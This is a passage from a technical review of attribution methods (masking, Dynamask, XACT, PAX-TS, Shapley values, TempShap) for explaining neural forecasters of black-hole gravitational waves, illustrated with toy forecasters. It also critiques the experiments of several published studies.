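|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x(t−1) and x(t) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x(t) only | −0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
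| x(t−11) only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking gives the right answer for A, which extrapolates from the last two samples, and for B, which copies from 11 steps back. It also shows that C uses both sources. D is the difficult case, because zeroing its last two samples triggers the switch to copying. Zeroing only $x(t)$ therefore does far more damage than zeroing the pair. An analyst who masked the last two samples, then $x(t-11)$, would conclude that D uses neither. Only a mask over all three samples exposes the backup. (Shapley values deal with this kind of redundancy by averaging over many combinations of masks.)

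The result also depends on the phase of the wave. If the next sample is a zero crossing, A's forecast with the last two samples masked is 0, which happens to be correct, so masking them appears not to reduce accuracy.

Overlap ignores amplitude, so it can fail to show a loss of accuracy. Masking the last two input samples makes C forecast half the correct value at every phase. A series of these one-step forecasts has the right shape but half the right amplitude, and its overlap with the true waveform is still 1.

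### Six masks on the inspiral

Tiki and colleagues zeroed six windows of the encoder's input, one at a time, and compared each forecast with the unaltered target. The table lists each window with estimates of how many wave cycles and how much of the input's energy it contains. The estimates come from the leading-order formulas for an equal-mass pair without spin.

| Window set to zero | Length | Cycles | Share of input energy |
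|---|---|---|---|
| −5000M to −4000M | 1000M | 5.2 | 12% |
| −4000M to −3000M | 1000M | 5.7 | 14% |
| −3000M to −2000M | 1000M | 6.5 | 17% |
| −2000M to −1000M | 1000M | 8.0 | 22% |
| −1000M to −200M | 800M | 9.3 | 29% |
| −200M to −120M | 80M | 1.5 | 5% |

Masking the early inspiral had a limited effect on the overlap, while masking windows close to the merger had a disproportionately large one. The 80M window stood out despite its length, because masking it lowered the overlaps and made them vary more between waveforms. Tiki and colleagues show these results as box plots without giving medians in the text, so the size of the effect is harder to cite than its direction.

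The paper describes the last mask as covering the final 200M, but it covers only 80M of that stretch. It leaves the last 20 time steps in place to preserve continuity between the encoder's input and the decoder's. Those 20 steps run from −120M to −100M, which implies a spacing of 1M and helps settle the doubt about the model's time step.

Because the last 20 steps are never masked, the experiment cannot detect whether the black-hole network relies heavily on the last few samples. Forecaster A, for example, would lose no accuracy under any of the six masks, because none of them covers the two samples it uses. The window from −200M to −120M is the latest one tested, and the steps after it could matter even more.

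The unequal lengths are a smaller problem. Since the shortest window had an outsized effect, length alone can't explain the result, and neither can the energy removed. But dividing each loss by the window's length would not make the comparison fair. A 1000M mask may cause a loss that none of its 80M parts would cause alone, because the forecaster can use the remaining parts to make up for a single missing one. Sliding an 80M mask along the whole inspiral would be better, and would take 61 positions, or about a second of computing per waveform. Repeating this with masks 1.5 cycles long would show whether the result depends on measuring length in time.

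### How the loss varies with mass, spin and viewing angle

Tiki and colleagues also calculated the Pearson correlation between the loss in overlap and each parameter of the binary. An appendix averages the losses in bins, which shows patterns that a single correlation can't, and these averages don't always match the correlations.

They report that the loss of overlap has a moderate negative correlation with mass ratio in the earliest windows, where nearly equal masses lose more, and grows steadily with mass ratio in later windows. They conclude that the early inspiral matters more for nearly equal masses. In the binned averages, however, the loss broadly rises with mass ratio in most windows, including early ones. The low correlation in the earliest window is largely due to a local effect near equal masses, so the conclusion depends on a narrow range at the edge of the training data, where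 forecasts from intact input are also less accurate. Between −1000M and −200M, the loss falls as the mass ratio rises, which doesn't fit the steady growth described in the main text.

The spin of the heavier black hole correlates most strongly with the loss in the final window, where the loss is larger if the spin points the same way as the orbital motion. Tiki and colleagues link this to the known growth of spin effects near the merger. The binned loss mostly rises with spin, apart from a dip below −0.5. Here too the trend reverses between −1000M and −200M. The spin of the lighter black hole makes little difference to the loss in any window.

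Both reversals occur in the same window, and the paper doesn't explain them. Spin effects that grow smoothly towards the merger would not obviously cause a reversal in one window that disappears in the next. Moving the mask's edges by a quarter of a cycle would be an easy way to check whether the reversals depend on where the edges fall.

The viewing angle correlates with the loss even in early windows, which Tiki and colleagues take as a sign that the network uses the angle's long-term effect on the wave. For binaries seen edge-on, the loss is almost zero except between −1000M and −120M. They warn against concluding that the network relies little on the early inspiral, because the cross polarisation nearly vanishes in an edge-on view and the mask has less signal to remove. The warning is sound, but the weak cross polarisation may not fully explain the low loss. At leading order the plus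 polarisation is still half as strong edge-on as face-on, and the mask removes that too.

In the final window, the loss also rises towards an inclination of π, where the observer looks at the orbit from below. This difference between the views from above and below must come from the trained network, not the physics. The binaries are non-precessing, so observers at inclinations θ and π − θ receive the same plus polarisation, and cross polarisations that differ only in sign. The two signals contain exactly the same information about the merger, so Tiki and colleagues can't be right to suggest that the late inspiral contains more information for binaries seen from below than for those seen from above.

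They also observe that binaries with more informative late inspirals tend to get better forecasts. Part of this correlation could come from how the loss is defined. The loss is the intact overlap minus the masked overlap, so a better intact forecast gives a larger loss when the masked overlap is the same. Most intact overlaps lie within about 0.01 of each other, so this matters mainly for the early windows, where the losses are small.

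### Lost information or an unfamiliar input

Masking supports a claim about reliance only if the forecast gets worse because information is missing, but zeroing a segment also changes the input in other ways.

Setting a sample to zero leaves its position code unchanged, and in Tiki and colleagues' model that code makes up 158 of the 160 numbers for each time step. The network therefore receives a wave height of zero at a known time rather than a missing value. Real waves pass through zero twice per cycle, so a single zero is normal and only the long run of zeros is unusual.

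The mask also creates a jump at each of its edges, between the wave's actual value and zero. To leading order, the wave's amplitude is about 2.4 times as large at −120M as at −4000M, so masks near the merger tend to create larger jumps. The earliest mask creates only one jump, because it starts where the input does. Both effects could make late windows look more important than they are.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests how much an unfamiliar input can reduce accuracy. Tiki and colleagues removed some of the weaker modes from both the test waveforms and their true continuations. These inputs have no gaps or jumps, yet the mean overlap fell from 0.996 to 0.986 when they kept modes up to ℓ = 3 (ℓ labels modes by their angular detail), and to 0.969 when they kept only those with ℓ = 2. Some of that loss may come from removing information about the masses and the viewing angle, which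 the weaker modes contain, but the network had also never seen waveforms without those modes. A masking loss of a few hundredths is therefore too small by itself to rule out unfamiliarity as the cause.

The sensitivity to the late inspiral could still be real. The most direct check is to repeat the experiment with several fills that are unnatural in different ways. If the same window stands out each time, the result is unlikely to be due to the forecaster's unfamiliarity with one fill.

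### Choosing a fill

Every fill has a cost, and the more realistic ones have a less obvious one:

| Fill | What it improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros with tapered edges | No jumps | The long silent stretch remains |
| Average of the training waveforms at each time step | Typical for that moment in the signal | Waves out of phase cancel, which often leaves something close to zero |
| Noise | Keeps the segment's energy | Unfamiliar to a network trained on noise-free waves, and needs repeated draws |
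| Smooth continuation of the surrounding wave | Looks like an inspiral | May restore the information it was meant to remove |
| Same segment of another waveform | Realistic within the segment | Phase jumps at the edges, and information about the wrong binary |

On a gravitational wave, some fills differ from zero in name only, such as the average over time that *CGS-Mask* (2023) uses.

Filling a masked segment with a moving average introduces a less visible bias. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021), in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, recommend fills built from neighbouring values, such as a Gaussian blur, a moving average, or an average over past values only. They argue that such fills respect the context of each value, which makes sense for a slowly changing medical record. On a wave, the effect depends on the average's width relative to the cycle length. A 100M average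 keeps about 64% of the wave's amplitude at the start of the inspiral, where cycles are long, but only about 9% at the end. The fill therefore removes much more of the late inspiral, which would make that part look more important even if the network used both parts equally. Setting the width to one local cycle avoids this.

A learned generator can fill masked segments more naturally. *TimeSAE* (2026) describes an earlier method, WinIT, that reconstructs masked values with a generative model to keep the input realistic, but warns that the results may still be unlike the forecaster's training data. On noise-free inspirals, a very good generator would also restore the original segment, a drawback it shares with any observational replacement.

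A simplified continuation may be more useful. The analyst could fill the segment with a wave that stays at the left edge's frequency, then blend it into the real wave at the right edge. This removes the gradual rise in frequency while keeping a plausible oscillation. A large loss would suggest that the forecaster uses the rise in frequency there, although the blending distorts the phase, which could account for part of the loss.

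When a masked segment is replaced with one from another waveform, the choice of donor waveform matters for the same reasons as in activation patching. Segments from donors with nearly the same parameters fit the surrounding input best, while averaging over donors from the whole training set tests the forecaster's dependence on the segment more broadly.

### Masks that grow from one end

An analyst can also mask a growing part of the window instead of one segment at a time. A mask that grows from the left removes the oldest samples first, and one that grows from the right removes the newest first. Plotting the overlap against mask length gives one curve for each direction. Each mask has only one edge inside the window, so jumps are less of a problem, but the silent stretch becomes very long.

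The toy forecasters have distinctive curves. Suppose that the window contains 12 samples, from $x(t-11)$ to $x(t)$, and the next sample is again a crest. If the mask grows from the left, B fails as soon as $x(t-11)$ is masked, while A remains exact until the mask reaches $x(t-1)$. If the mask grows from the right, A fails at once, and B remains exact until $x(t-11)$ is masked. D's forecast drops to −0.5 when this second mask covers $x(t)$, returns to 1 when it also covers $x(t-1)$, and falls to 0 only when it covers the whole window. A curve that recovers as the mask grows is a sign that the forecaster has switched to a different rule.

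For a black-hole forecaster, the two curves together can reveal redundancy in the input. If the overlap stays high in both directions until the mask covers more than half the window, either half of the inspiral is enough for a good forecast. Masking one segment at a time would show only that the network can do without any one segment. With 49 segments, computing both curves takes 98 forecasts in total, or less than two seconds for Tiki and colleagues' network.

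The curves are harder to read as attributions because the drop in overlap when the mask removes a segment depends on what it has already removed. The same segment can therefore get very different credit in the two directions.

### Learning the mask

The masks so far have fixed positions. Dynamask, the method that Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed, instead searches for the mask that keeps the forecast intact while hiding as much of the input as possible. Every sample gets a mask value $m_j$ between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the sample and 0 replaces it with the fill $\mu_j$. With a moving-average fill, the method adjusts the values by gradient descent to minimise

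$$\sum_h\big(F_h(x')-F_h(x)\big)^2+\lambda\,\lVert \mathrm{sort}(m)-r_a\rVert^2,\qquad x'_j=m_jx_j+(1-m_j)\mu_j.$$

The squared term measures how much masking changes the forecast, so the method doesn't need the true continuation. In the other term, $r_a$ is a sorted list with a fraction $a$ of its entries equal to one and the rest zero. This term pushes the mask to keep that fraction of the input and hide the rest. Raising $a$ from a small value reveals parts of the input in order of importance. A further term discourages masks that change quickly from one time step to the next.

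As written, the method finds one mask for the whole forecast. To see which segments matter for the ringdown, the analyst would restrict the squared term to the predicted steps after the merger.

*Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions* (2023) distinguishes two goals for learned masks. In the preservation game, which Dynamask uses, the mask keeps as little data as possible while holding the prediction steady. In the deletion game, the mask hides as little data as possible while changing the prediction as much as possible. If the mask can keep only one sample and the fill is zero, the preservation game selects $x(t-11)$ because that sample alone gives an exact forecast, even though D doesn't use it. If the mask can hide only one sample, the deletion game selects $x(t)$ in the crest example, which is only one of the two samples that D uses.

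The preservation game is probably unstable on noise-free inspirals, because many small parts of the window may each be enough for a good forecast, and gradient descent will settle on one of them. Running the search from several random starting masks would show whether it selects the same segments each time. If each run keeps a different part of the inspiral, the masks show that the input is redundant and shouldn't be used to rank segments by importance.

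Later methods mostly change the fill that replaces masked input or the units that are masked. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (Frehr, Pelayo and colleagues, 2026) traces this development. ExtrMask trains a second network to produce the fill, and ContraLSP constrains that fill further. TimeX trains a substitute model to handle masked inputs, which makes them less unfamiliar, but the explanation then depends on how well the substitute copies the original model.

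Frehr and colleagues' method, XACT, masks the coefficients of a time-frequency transform, such as a short-time Fourier transform, and converts the result back into a signal. They tested it on classifiers. In a synthetic test, a pair of tones in one short time frame determined the class, and up to four irrelevant tones appeared elsewhere. XACT's two highest-ranked coefficients were correct 97.0% of the time, compared with 93.3% for FreqRISE, which tries thousands of random masks, and 83.6% for layer-wise relevance propagation, which computes relevance scores backwards through the network.

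The results on real recordings were mixed. XACT's explanations of a sleep-stage classifier were sparse and fairly smooth, but restoring the coefficients it ranked highest recovered the correct class less well than restoring those FreqRISE ranked highest. With only part of the signal restored using FreqRISE, the classifier gave the true class an average probability of 0.95, although it is right only 80% of the time on intact recordings, which shows how oddly a network can behave on masked inputs. Frehr and colleagues conclude that such scores should be interpreted with care.

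Unlike a time mask, a time-frequency mask could remove a weaker mode from one stretch of the inspiral and leave the dominant one in place, because the modes of a black-hole signal oscillate at different multiples of the orbital frequency. To apply XACT to a forecaster, the analyst would need to replace the classification error in its objective with the squared change in the forecast. XACT also has a setting that penalises keeping coefficients with very little energy, which suppresses noise but might also hide a faint mode in the early inspiral.

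### Small perturbations at several scales

All these masks make large changes. Kreuzer, Zdravkovic and Papapetrou (2025), in *PAX-TS*, make small ones, designed specifically for forecasters. Their method raises or lowers the input around one time step $t$ by up to 10%, with a smooth fall-off on both sides:

$$x'_i=x_i\,(1+\alpha\,w_p\,w_a),\qquad w_p=e^{-s((i-t)/w)^2},\qquad w_a=\frac{\min(x_i,x_t)}{\max(x_i,x_t)+\epsilon}.$$

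Here $\alpha$ sets the size and direction of the change. The weight $w_p$ shrinks the change with distance from $t$ and is zero beyond $w$ steps, while $w_a$ reduces it for neighbours whose values differ from $x_t$. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The method then divides the change in some property of the forecast, such as its maximum or its value at one horizon, by the distance between the original and altered inputs. It averages this ratio over several values of $\alpha$, reversing its sign when $\alpha$ is negative.

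The method works at several levels of detail. Perturbing each input step in turn and recording the change in each predicted step gives a lag-by-horizon map. Perturbing one channel at a time shows which forecasts depend on that channel. In Tiki and colleagues' model, this would show how much the plus-polarisation forecast depends on the cross polarisation. Kreuzer and colleagues also shift summary properties of the input, such as its mean, variance or trend. For an inspiral, the natural equivalents would be amplitude, frequency and rate of frequency change.

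They applied the method to seven forecasters on ten datasets, with 20 input steps and 20 predicted steps, and sorted the maps into six patterns. The error in this table is relative to a naive forecast, so 1 means no improvement on it:

| Pattern in the map | Cases | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative regions | 5 | 0.29 |
| Diagonals across the whole window | 12 | 0.42 |
| Diagonals over the last season only | 6 | 0.46 |
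| Other | 5 | 0.71 |
| Last time step only | 24 | 0.96 |
| Almost entirely positive or negative | 8 | 0.97 |

On monthly rainfall, for example, an accurate transformer's map had diagonals spaced a year apart, much like B's, while a weaker recurrent network relied mostly on the last month. Kreuzer and colleagues treat these patterns as indicators of performance, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the dataset. On a series that is very hard to predict, even a good model may do little better than repeat the last value. The link between pattern and performance also fails for smooth waves, since A forecasts them exactly while relying only on the last two samples.

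The perturbation is defined for positive series, so it needs changing before anyone uses it on a wave. Its size is proportional to the wave's height, so it vanishes at every zero crossing, as integrated gradients do with a zero reference. Negative values can also make the weight $w_a$ negative. For values of 0.5 and −0.5, it is about −1, which reverses the intended change.

A better version for an inspiral would treat amplitude and timing separately. If the wave is $H\cos\phi$, the analyst could replace it with

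$$x'=H\,(1+\alpha w)\cos(\phi+\beta w),$$

where $w$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and back over the chosen segment. Setting β to zero changes only the amplitude, and setting α to zero changes only the phase. A phase change has its largest effect exactly at the zero crossings, where scaling has none. Shifting the phase of A's last two samples by 0.1 radians, for instance, shifts its forecast by 0.1 radians, while the same shift at $x(t-11)$ leaves A unchanged and shifts B's forecast. For signals with several modes, the analyst would alter each mode before adding them together, by an amount that matches its multiple of the orbital phase.

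Small changes keep the input much closer to the training data than zeros do, but they can't show what would happen if the segment were gone. Kreuzer and colleagues found that the change ratio stays nearly constant for different sizes of $\alpha$, which means that the forecasters were responding almost linearly. In that range the method measures much the same thing as a gradient, without needing access to the network's internals. If small changes to a segment have a strong effect but masking it causes little loss, the network may be using the segment but able to replace it, as D replaces its last two samples.

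## Dividing credit among segments that carry the same information

Masking one segment at a time made forecaster D look as if it used neither its last two samples, here called the late segment, nor its backup $x(t-11)$, the early segment. The table gives the forecasts for every combination of the two segments, for D and for C, which always uses both. As before, the next sample is a crest, so the correct forecast is 1, and masking sets samples to zero:

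| Segments kept | Forecast of C | Forecast of D |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| early only | 0.5 | 1 |
| late only | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Masking one segment at a time gives each of D's two segments zero credit, although together they account for the whole forecast. Restoring one segment at a time to an empty window gives each full credit, so the total is 2 instead of 1.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, average each segment's contribution over every order in which the segments could be restored to the input. With two segments there are two orders. If D's late segment is restored first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 1 and the early segment adds nothing. In the other order, the early segment raises the forecast and the late one adds nothing. Each segment therefore gets one half, and the halves add up to the change from 0 to 1.

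### What half each means

It would be a mistake to read those halves as a description of how D works. On the intact input D makes no use of $x(t-11)$, and its gradient correctly gives everything to the late segment. The measures answer different questions:

| Measure for D | Late | Early | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.73 and −1 | 0 | Which samples does D compute from on this input? |
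| Remove one segment | 0 | 0 | Which segment would the forecast suffer without? |
| Restore one segment | 1 | 1 | Which segment would be enough on its own? |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ | What does each segment add on average, over all orders? |

C's segments also get half each, even though C always uses both. Shapley values alone therefore can't separate a network that combines two sources from one that keeps a source in reserve. The four forecasts behind them can, through the interaction

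$$I=v(\text{both})-v(\text{late})-v(\text{early})+v(\text{neither}),$$

where $v$ is the payoff, the quantity whose credit we want to divide. With the forecast as payoff, $I$ is 0 for C and −1 for D. The calculation needs no extra runs, so it makes sense to report it beside the Shapley values.

$I$ depends on the choice of payoff. With negative squared error, C's four payoffs are −1, −0.25, −0.25 and 0, so $I$ is −0.5. C then looks partly redundant only because halving an error quarters its square.

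### The formula and the effect of the segmentation

For a set $N$ of $n$ segments, the Shapley value of segment $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big],\qquad \sum_i\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing).$$

The bracketed term is the payoff that segment $i$ adds when the segments in $S$ are already present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those segments come before $i$. The second equation is the efficiency property, which means that the credits add up to the difference between the payoff with every segment intact and the payoff with every segment masked.

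*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2025) lists three further properties that, together with efficiency, uniquely determine this formula. Segments with identical roles get equal credit, a segment that never changes the payoff gets zero credit, and when payoffs are added, each segment's credit is the sum of its credits for the separate payoffs. The zero-credit rule doesn't apply to D's early segment, because that segment changes the payoff when the late segment is missing.

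Efficiency fixes the total credit, but the shares depend on how the analyst divides the window. If any one of $n$ segments is enough for a perfect forecast, each gets $1/n$ of the credit. With one early and one late segment, the late half of the window gets 50%. If the analyst splits that half into four segments, each still sufficient, the half gets 80%, although the network hasn't changed.

Unequal segment lengths also complicate the division of credit. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) divides a segment's credit by its length to get values for single time points. If Tiki and colleagues' six masking windows were fully interchangeable, each would get one sixth of the credit, and dividing by length would make the 80M window look 12.5 times as important per unit of time as a 1000M window. Equal segments are safer, and repeating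 the attribution with a second segmentation would show how far the ranking depends on where the cuts fall.

The Shapley values for D also depend on the segmentation. If each of its three samples is treated as a separate segment, the values at the crest are 1.33 for $x(t)$, −0.67 for $x(t-1)$ and 0.33 for $x(t-11)$. Together, $x(t)$ and $x(t-1)$ now get two thirds of the credit, up from one half.

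Owen values, a variant that Hertel and colleagues use, prevent this shift by dividing credit among groups before dividing it within them. If the late samples form one group, those samples get 1.25 and −0.75, which add up to the original 0.5. An analyst could use the same approach to give the early and late inspiral fixed group shares while examining finer segments within each.

### How many runs it takes

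An exact answer needs one forecast for every combination of kept segments, or $2^n$ runs. Each run returns the whole forecast, so the same runs serve every horizon. At 18 milliseconds per forecast, the speed of Tiki and colleagues' network, the costs per waveform are:

| Units | Runs for an exact answer | Runs for 32 random orders and their reverses | Practical time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 segments | 64 | not needed | 1.2 seconds |
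| 49 segments | about 6 × 10¹⁴ | 3,200 | 58 seconds |
| 2,450 samples | a number with 738 digits | about 157,000 | 47 minutes |

Sampling starts from a fully masked window and restores the segments one at a time in a random order. The change in $v$ at each step is one estimate of that segment's contribution. One order takes $n+1$ runs, and the average over many orders converges on the Shapley values. The changes along any single order add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so the total is a useful check for coding errors, but it will be correct even if the analyst has sampled too few orders.

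Also running each order in reverse makes the estimates more stable. In an order and its reverse, each member of any pair of segments comes before the other exactly once. If the payoff contains only individual and pairwise effects, one order and its reverse give the exact answer. Zhao and colleagues prove that this condition holds for any linear forecaster, including A, B and C, under squared error.

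The benefit of pairing an order with its reverse varies among nonlinear networks. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, one such pair gave relative errors of 6% to 24% for five of six nonlinear models, compared with 36% to 60% for two unrelated orders. The sixth, a transformer forecasting exchange rates, had an error of 175% with one pair and 36% with 32 pairs. Repeating the estimate with a new set of orders is worthwhile before interpreting fine detail in a map.

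KernelSHAP, a common alternative, fits a linear model to the payoffs of sampled combinations, with one coefficient for each segment. It gives a combination of $s$ segments the weight

$$\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

With six segments, the fit weights each combination of one or five segments six times as heavily as each combination of three. The coefficients then equal the Shapley values if the fit uses every combination and exactly matches the values for the empty and intact windows.

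### Removing segments without a fill

Most of these methods replace missing segments with reference values, but Hertel and colleagues block attention to the missing segments. Their transformer, SHAPformer, forecasts a week of hourly electricity demand from the week before, with each past day as a segment. To prepare it for missing days, they hid each day with a probability of 50% during training. Its error on real data was 265.9 megawatts, compared with 263.1 for an ordinary transformer. An exact explanation took 0.6 seconds, while a standard approximation that fills in missing segments with sampled values took 484 seconds on the ordinary transformer.

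The drawback is that the explanation describes a specially trained network. Hertel and colleagues point out that SHAPformer learns to predict from any of several correlated inputs, whereas a network trained on complete windows may depend on an arbitrary combination of them. They consider this an advantage of SHAPformer because they want explanations that also describe the data. For someone who wants to understand an existing black-hole forecaster, it is a reason not to substitute a retrained one. On noise-free inspirals, the retrained network would probably learn to forecast from almost any segment, and its Shapley values could be nearly equal regardless of which segments the original network relies on.

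Some general-purpose forecasters accept inputs of any length, so they need no retraining when segments are left out. *On the Encoding of Calendar Features in Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides the past into four groups and leaves out the ones not being tested. Khan et al. and Tiki et al. trained their networks on windows of one fixed length, so a shortened window would be as unlike the training data as a masked one.

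### Gravitational-wave forecasters

No one appears to have published a Shapley analysis of a gravitational-wave forecaster. Khan and colleagues interpret attention maps, and Tiki and colleagues mask one window at a time, which cannot show whether the early inspiral is unimportant or whether other windows carry the same information.

Running the forecaster on all 64 combinations of their six windows would help to settle this, but the stretch from −120M to −100M would be present in every run. Treating that stretch as a seventh segment, and masking the decoder's copy of the last sample along with it, would bring the total to 128 runs, or 2.3 seconds per waveform.

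The fully masked forecast also limits the credit available to divide. If its overlap is 0.80 and the intact overlap is 0.996, the Shapley values divide only the difference, 0.196.

Researchers have computed Shapley values for other gravitational-wave tasks. *Combining gravitational wave search pipelines to find subthreshold signals in GWTC-5.0* (2026) uses them to explain classifiers that combine results from several searches. *CASPER* (2026) trains a second network that, in a single pass, estimates each pixel's credit for a signal detector's output.

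*The Generalization Gap in Machine Learning EoS Inference* (2026) measures how much each frequency band contributes to a model's inferences about dense matter from the gravitational waves of collapsing stars. The most important bands lie between 375 and 500 Hz, but the paper cautions that rotation and other properties of the star also shape these bands. High credit there doesn't mean that the model has learned a rule that transfers to other simulations. The same caution would apply to a large Shapley value for the late inspiral.

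### TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP

Methods for time series were first developed for classifiers. *TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) applies KernelSHAP to a recurrent network that detects bank account takeovers. It divides credit among the events in an account's history, such as logins and payments, and replaces the events it leaves out with average values.

Long histories made the estimates unreliable, so the algorithm groups old events together. It starts from the latest event and moves a dividing line back through the history, computing Shapley values for the two sides at each position. Each computation uses the same four combinations as D's table. Once the older side's value falls below a threshold, the algorithm treats all the events on that side as a single unit.

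With a threshold of 0.025, this reduced the median history from 138.5 units to 14. The share of histories short enough to calculate exactly within 32,000 runs rose from 10% to 58.3%. The standard deviation over ten repetitions fell from 1.71 times the mean, but only to 0.98 times.

On average, the latest event accounted for 41% of the fraud score. But in one of the two histories that Bento and colleagues examine closely, the latest payment contributed only 0.001, while an event four places earlier contributed 0.48. They conclude that the earlier events were already sufficient. Yet if the latest payment had carried the same evidence as those events, it would have received a share of the credit, as D's early segment does. Its near-zero value suggests that it added little in any combination, unless positive and negative effects cancelled.

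Nayebi, Tipirneni and colleagues (2022), in *WindowSHAP*, object that the oldest inputs aren't always the least important. This objection is serious for inspirals, because Khan and colleagues' attention map highlights the early part when the model forecasts the ringdown. WindowSHAP treats each stretch of time as a unit, however old it is. On hospital records with 120 hourly steps, merging ten steps into each window cut computing time by 80%.

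One version of WindowSHAP starts with the whole series as a single window and repeatedly halves any window whose Shapley value exceeds a threshold. The published rule compares the signed value with the threshold, so it never divides a window with a large negative contribution. For an oscillating forecast, the rule should at least use the absolute value.

That wouldn't solve cancellation within a window. When A predicts a zero crossing, the contributions of its last two input samples cancel, so a window containing them gets a total of zero and isn't split, although those samples determine the forecast. Nayebi and colleagues consider such cancellation an advantage because they take a small total to show that the window is insignificant, which can be wrong for a wave.

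### TempShap and its tests on known signals

TempShap, the method of Zhao and colleagues, assigns credit to single cells instead of windows, where a cell is the value of one variable at one input time. When a cell is left out, the variable's training mean replaces it. The payoff is the negative squared error, so credit is positive if the cell made the forecast more accurate on average and negative if it made the forecast less accurate. Each predicted step has its own payoff, which gives the result both an input-time axis and a horizon axis. For a forecaster with one input signal, the result is a complete lag-by-horizon map.

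Zhao and colleagues first trained a recurrent network on artificial series with 24 steps and eight variables. Only two variables mattered, one at steps 8 to 11 and the other at steps 16 to 19. TempShap ranked both in the top two, and the average times of the credit it gave them were 9.7 and 17.0, close to the true 9.5 and 17.5. In two further tests, its estimates followed a planted effect that weakened by 15% with each predicted step, and preserved the fixed ranking of four variables while all their effects shrank.

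These results are good evidence that the method can locate a signal that exists in one place. However, Zhao and colleagues generated the values at different times independently, so no other part of the window carried the same information as the planted steps. In an inspiral, the values at different times are closely related, so different segments carry much of the same information.

A smaller test compares the estimates with exact values over all 4,096 combinations of 12 cells. The rank correlation between the two across cells is 0.91. Their average times are less informative. Both are 2.54, near the planted 2.5, but a completely flat profile would also average 2.5, the midpoint of this six-step window.

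Credit for a linear forecaster's prediction also has an exact formula, which multiplies each cell's weight by the difference between its value and the reference. TempShap matched this formula perfectly for the linear forecaster DLinear on three real datasets. Because each cell in a linear model contributes the same amount in every order, the match mainly confirms that the code is correct.

In the earlier example of two noisy copies of one signal, with a correlation of 0.98, removing one cell at a time credited the pair with only 50% of its joint value, while TempShap credited it with 104%. Zhao and colleagues say the shortfall occurs because the remaining copy compensates for the missing one.

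A network that averages the copies would produce almost the same 50%. Removing one copy halves its forecast and causes a quarter of the squared error that removing both would cause, so the errors from the two single removals add up to half the error from removing both. The experiment therefore resembles C more than D. It shows that TempShap preserves the pair's total, but not that the network had a backup it could switch to.

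### TempShap on real forecasters

The real series are hourly weather from Jena, hourly measurements from an electrical transformer (ETTh1), and daily exchange rates. Zhao and colleagues trained an LSTM (a recurrent network), a small transformer model and DLinear on each series. Every model takes 24 steps as input and predicts 24.

The test deleted cells in each method's order of importance and gave higher scores the earlier accuracy fell. When the training mean replaced deleted cells, TempShap's ranking scored higher than one-at-a-time removal in 26 of 27 runs, and higher than PAX-TS, which uses small perturbations, in 24.

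The size of the advantage varied greatly. For DLinear on the Jena data, TempShap scored 1.95, against 0.90 for one-at-a-time removal and 0.81 for PAX-TS. For the LSTM on ETTh1, the same methods scored 0.93, 0.92 and 0.91, in that order. A score above 1 is possible because deleting cells in TempShap's order removes the helpful ones first and leaves the harmful ones, which can make the forecast worse than one from a fully masked window. Much of the advantage came from ranking cells by signed values. With absolute values, TempShap did about as well as PAX-TS.

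The result reversed when Zhao and colleagues kept the rankings but filled deleted cells with values estimated from the remaining ones. These are the median scores over the 27 runs:

| Fill during deletion | TempShap | TempShap, absolute values | One-at-a-time removal | PAX-TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training mean | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| Estimated from remaining cells | 0.097 | 0.269 | 0.216 | 0.212 |

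With the estimated fill, TempShap beat PAX-TS in only 3 runs and one-at-a-time removal in 11. The fill was poor for ETTh1, where it did worse than the training mean in 22 of 72 checks. But even without that dataset, TempShap beat one-at-a-time removal in only 5 of 18 runs. Zhao and colleagues have no explanation for the reversal. A ranking that works with one fill may therefore be unreliable with another, even on the same network.

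They also found no consistent preference for recent inputs. The average time step, weighted by credit, ranged from 11.4 to 14.3, where 0 is the oldest step and 23 the newest. The LSTM had the latest average on the weather and exchange-rate data, and the transformer had the latest on ETTh1. This is evidence against assuming that one type of network always relies most on the recent past. But most of the profiles were nearly flat, and a flat profile averages 11.5, so these averages are little help in locating any sharp peaks.

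The results varied more across the forecast horizon. The ranking of variables by accumulated credit settled at the first predicted step in some cases, but not until steps 16 and 17 for the LSTM and transformer on the weather data. A black-hole forecaster's ranking of segments could also change between the merger and the ringdown, and a single score for the whole forecast would not show that change.

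### Limits on an inspiral

Moving from variables to time segments is straightforward. *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026) defines its units as groups of variables over stretches of time, so the plus and cross polarisations could form one unit when the question is only about time. The fill, the meaning of the credit and the payoff are harder problems.

The two segments get equal credit in D only when masking uses exact zeros. If the fill is 0.01, D never switches to its backup. Keeping only the early segment then gives a forecast of about 0.007, the same as keeping neither, so the late segment gets all the credit. Both results are calculated correctly, and they differ because the two fills give the network different inputs. For a real forecaster, a segment whose credit disappears under a second fill may matter only when the input is unnatural in the way the first fill makes it.

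Shapley values can also credit an input that played no part in the forecast being explained. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that for some functions, irrelevant inputs get nonzero values and relevant inputs get zero. It concludes that users should expect Shapley values to mislead them. Proving that such functions exist doesn't justify that conclusion, but D shows that the problem can occur even with a simple function.

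TempShap's squared-error payoff also requires the true continuation, which isn't available while a real signal is still arriving. In that case, the payoff can instead be the predicted value or its distance from the forecast from the intact input.

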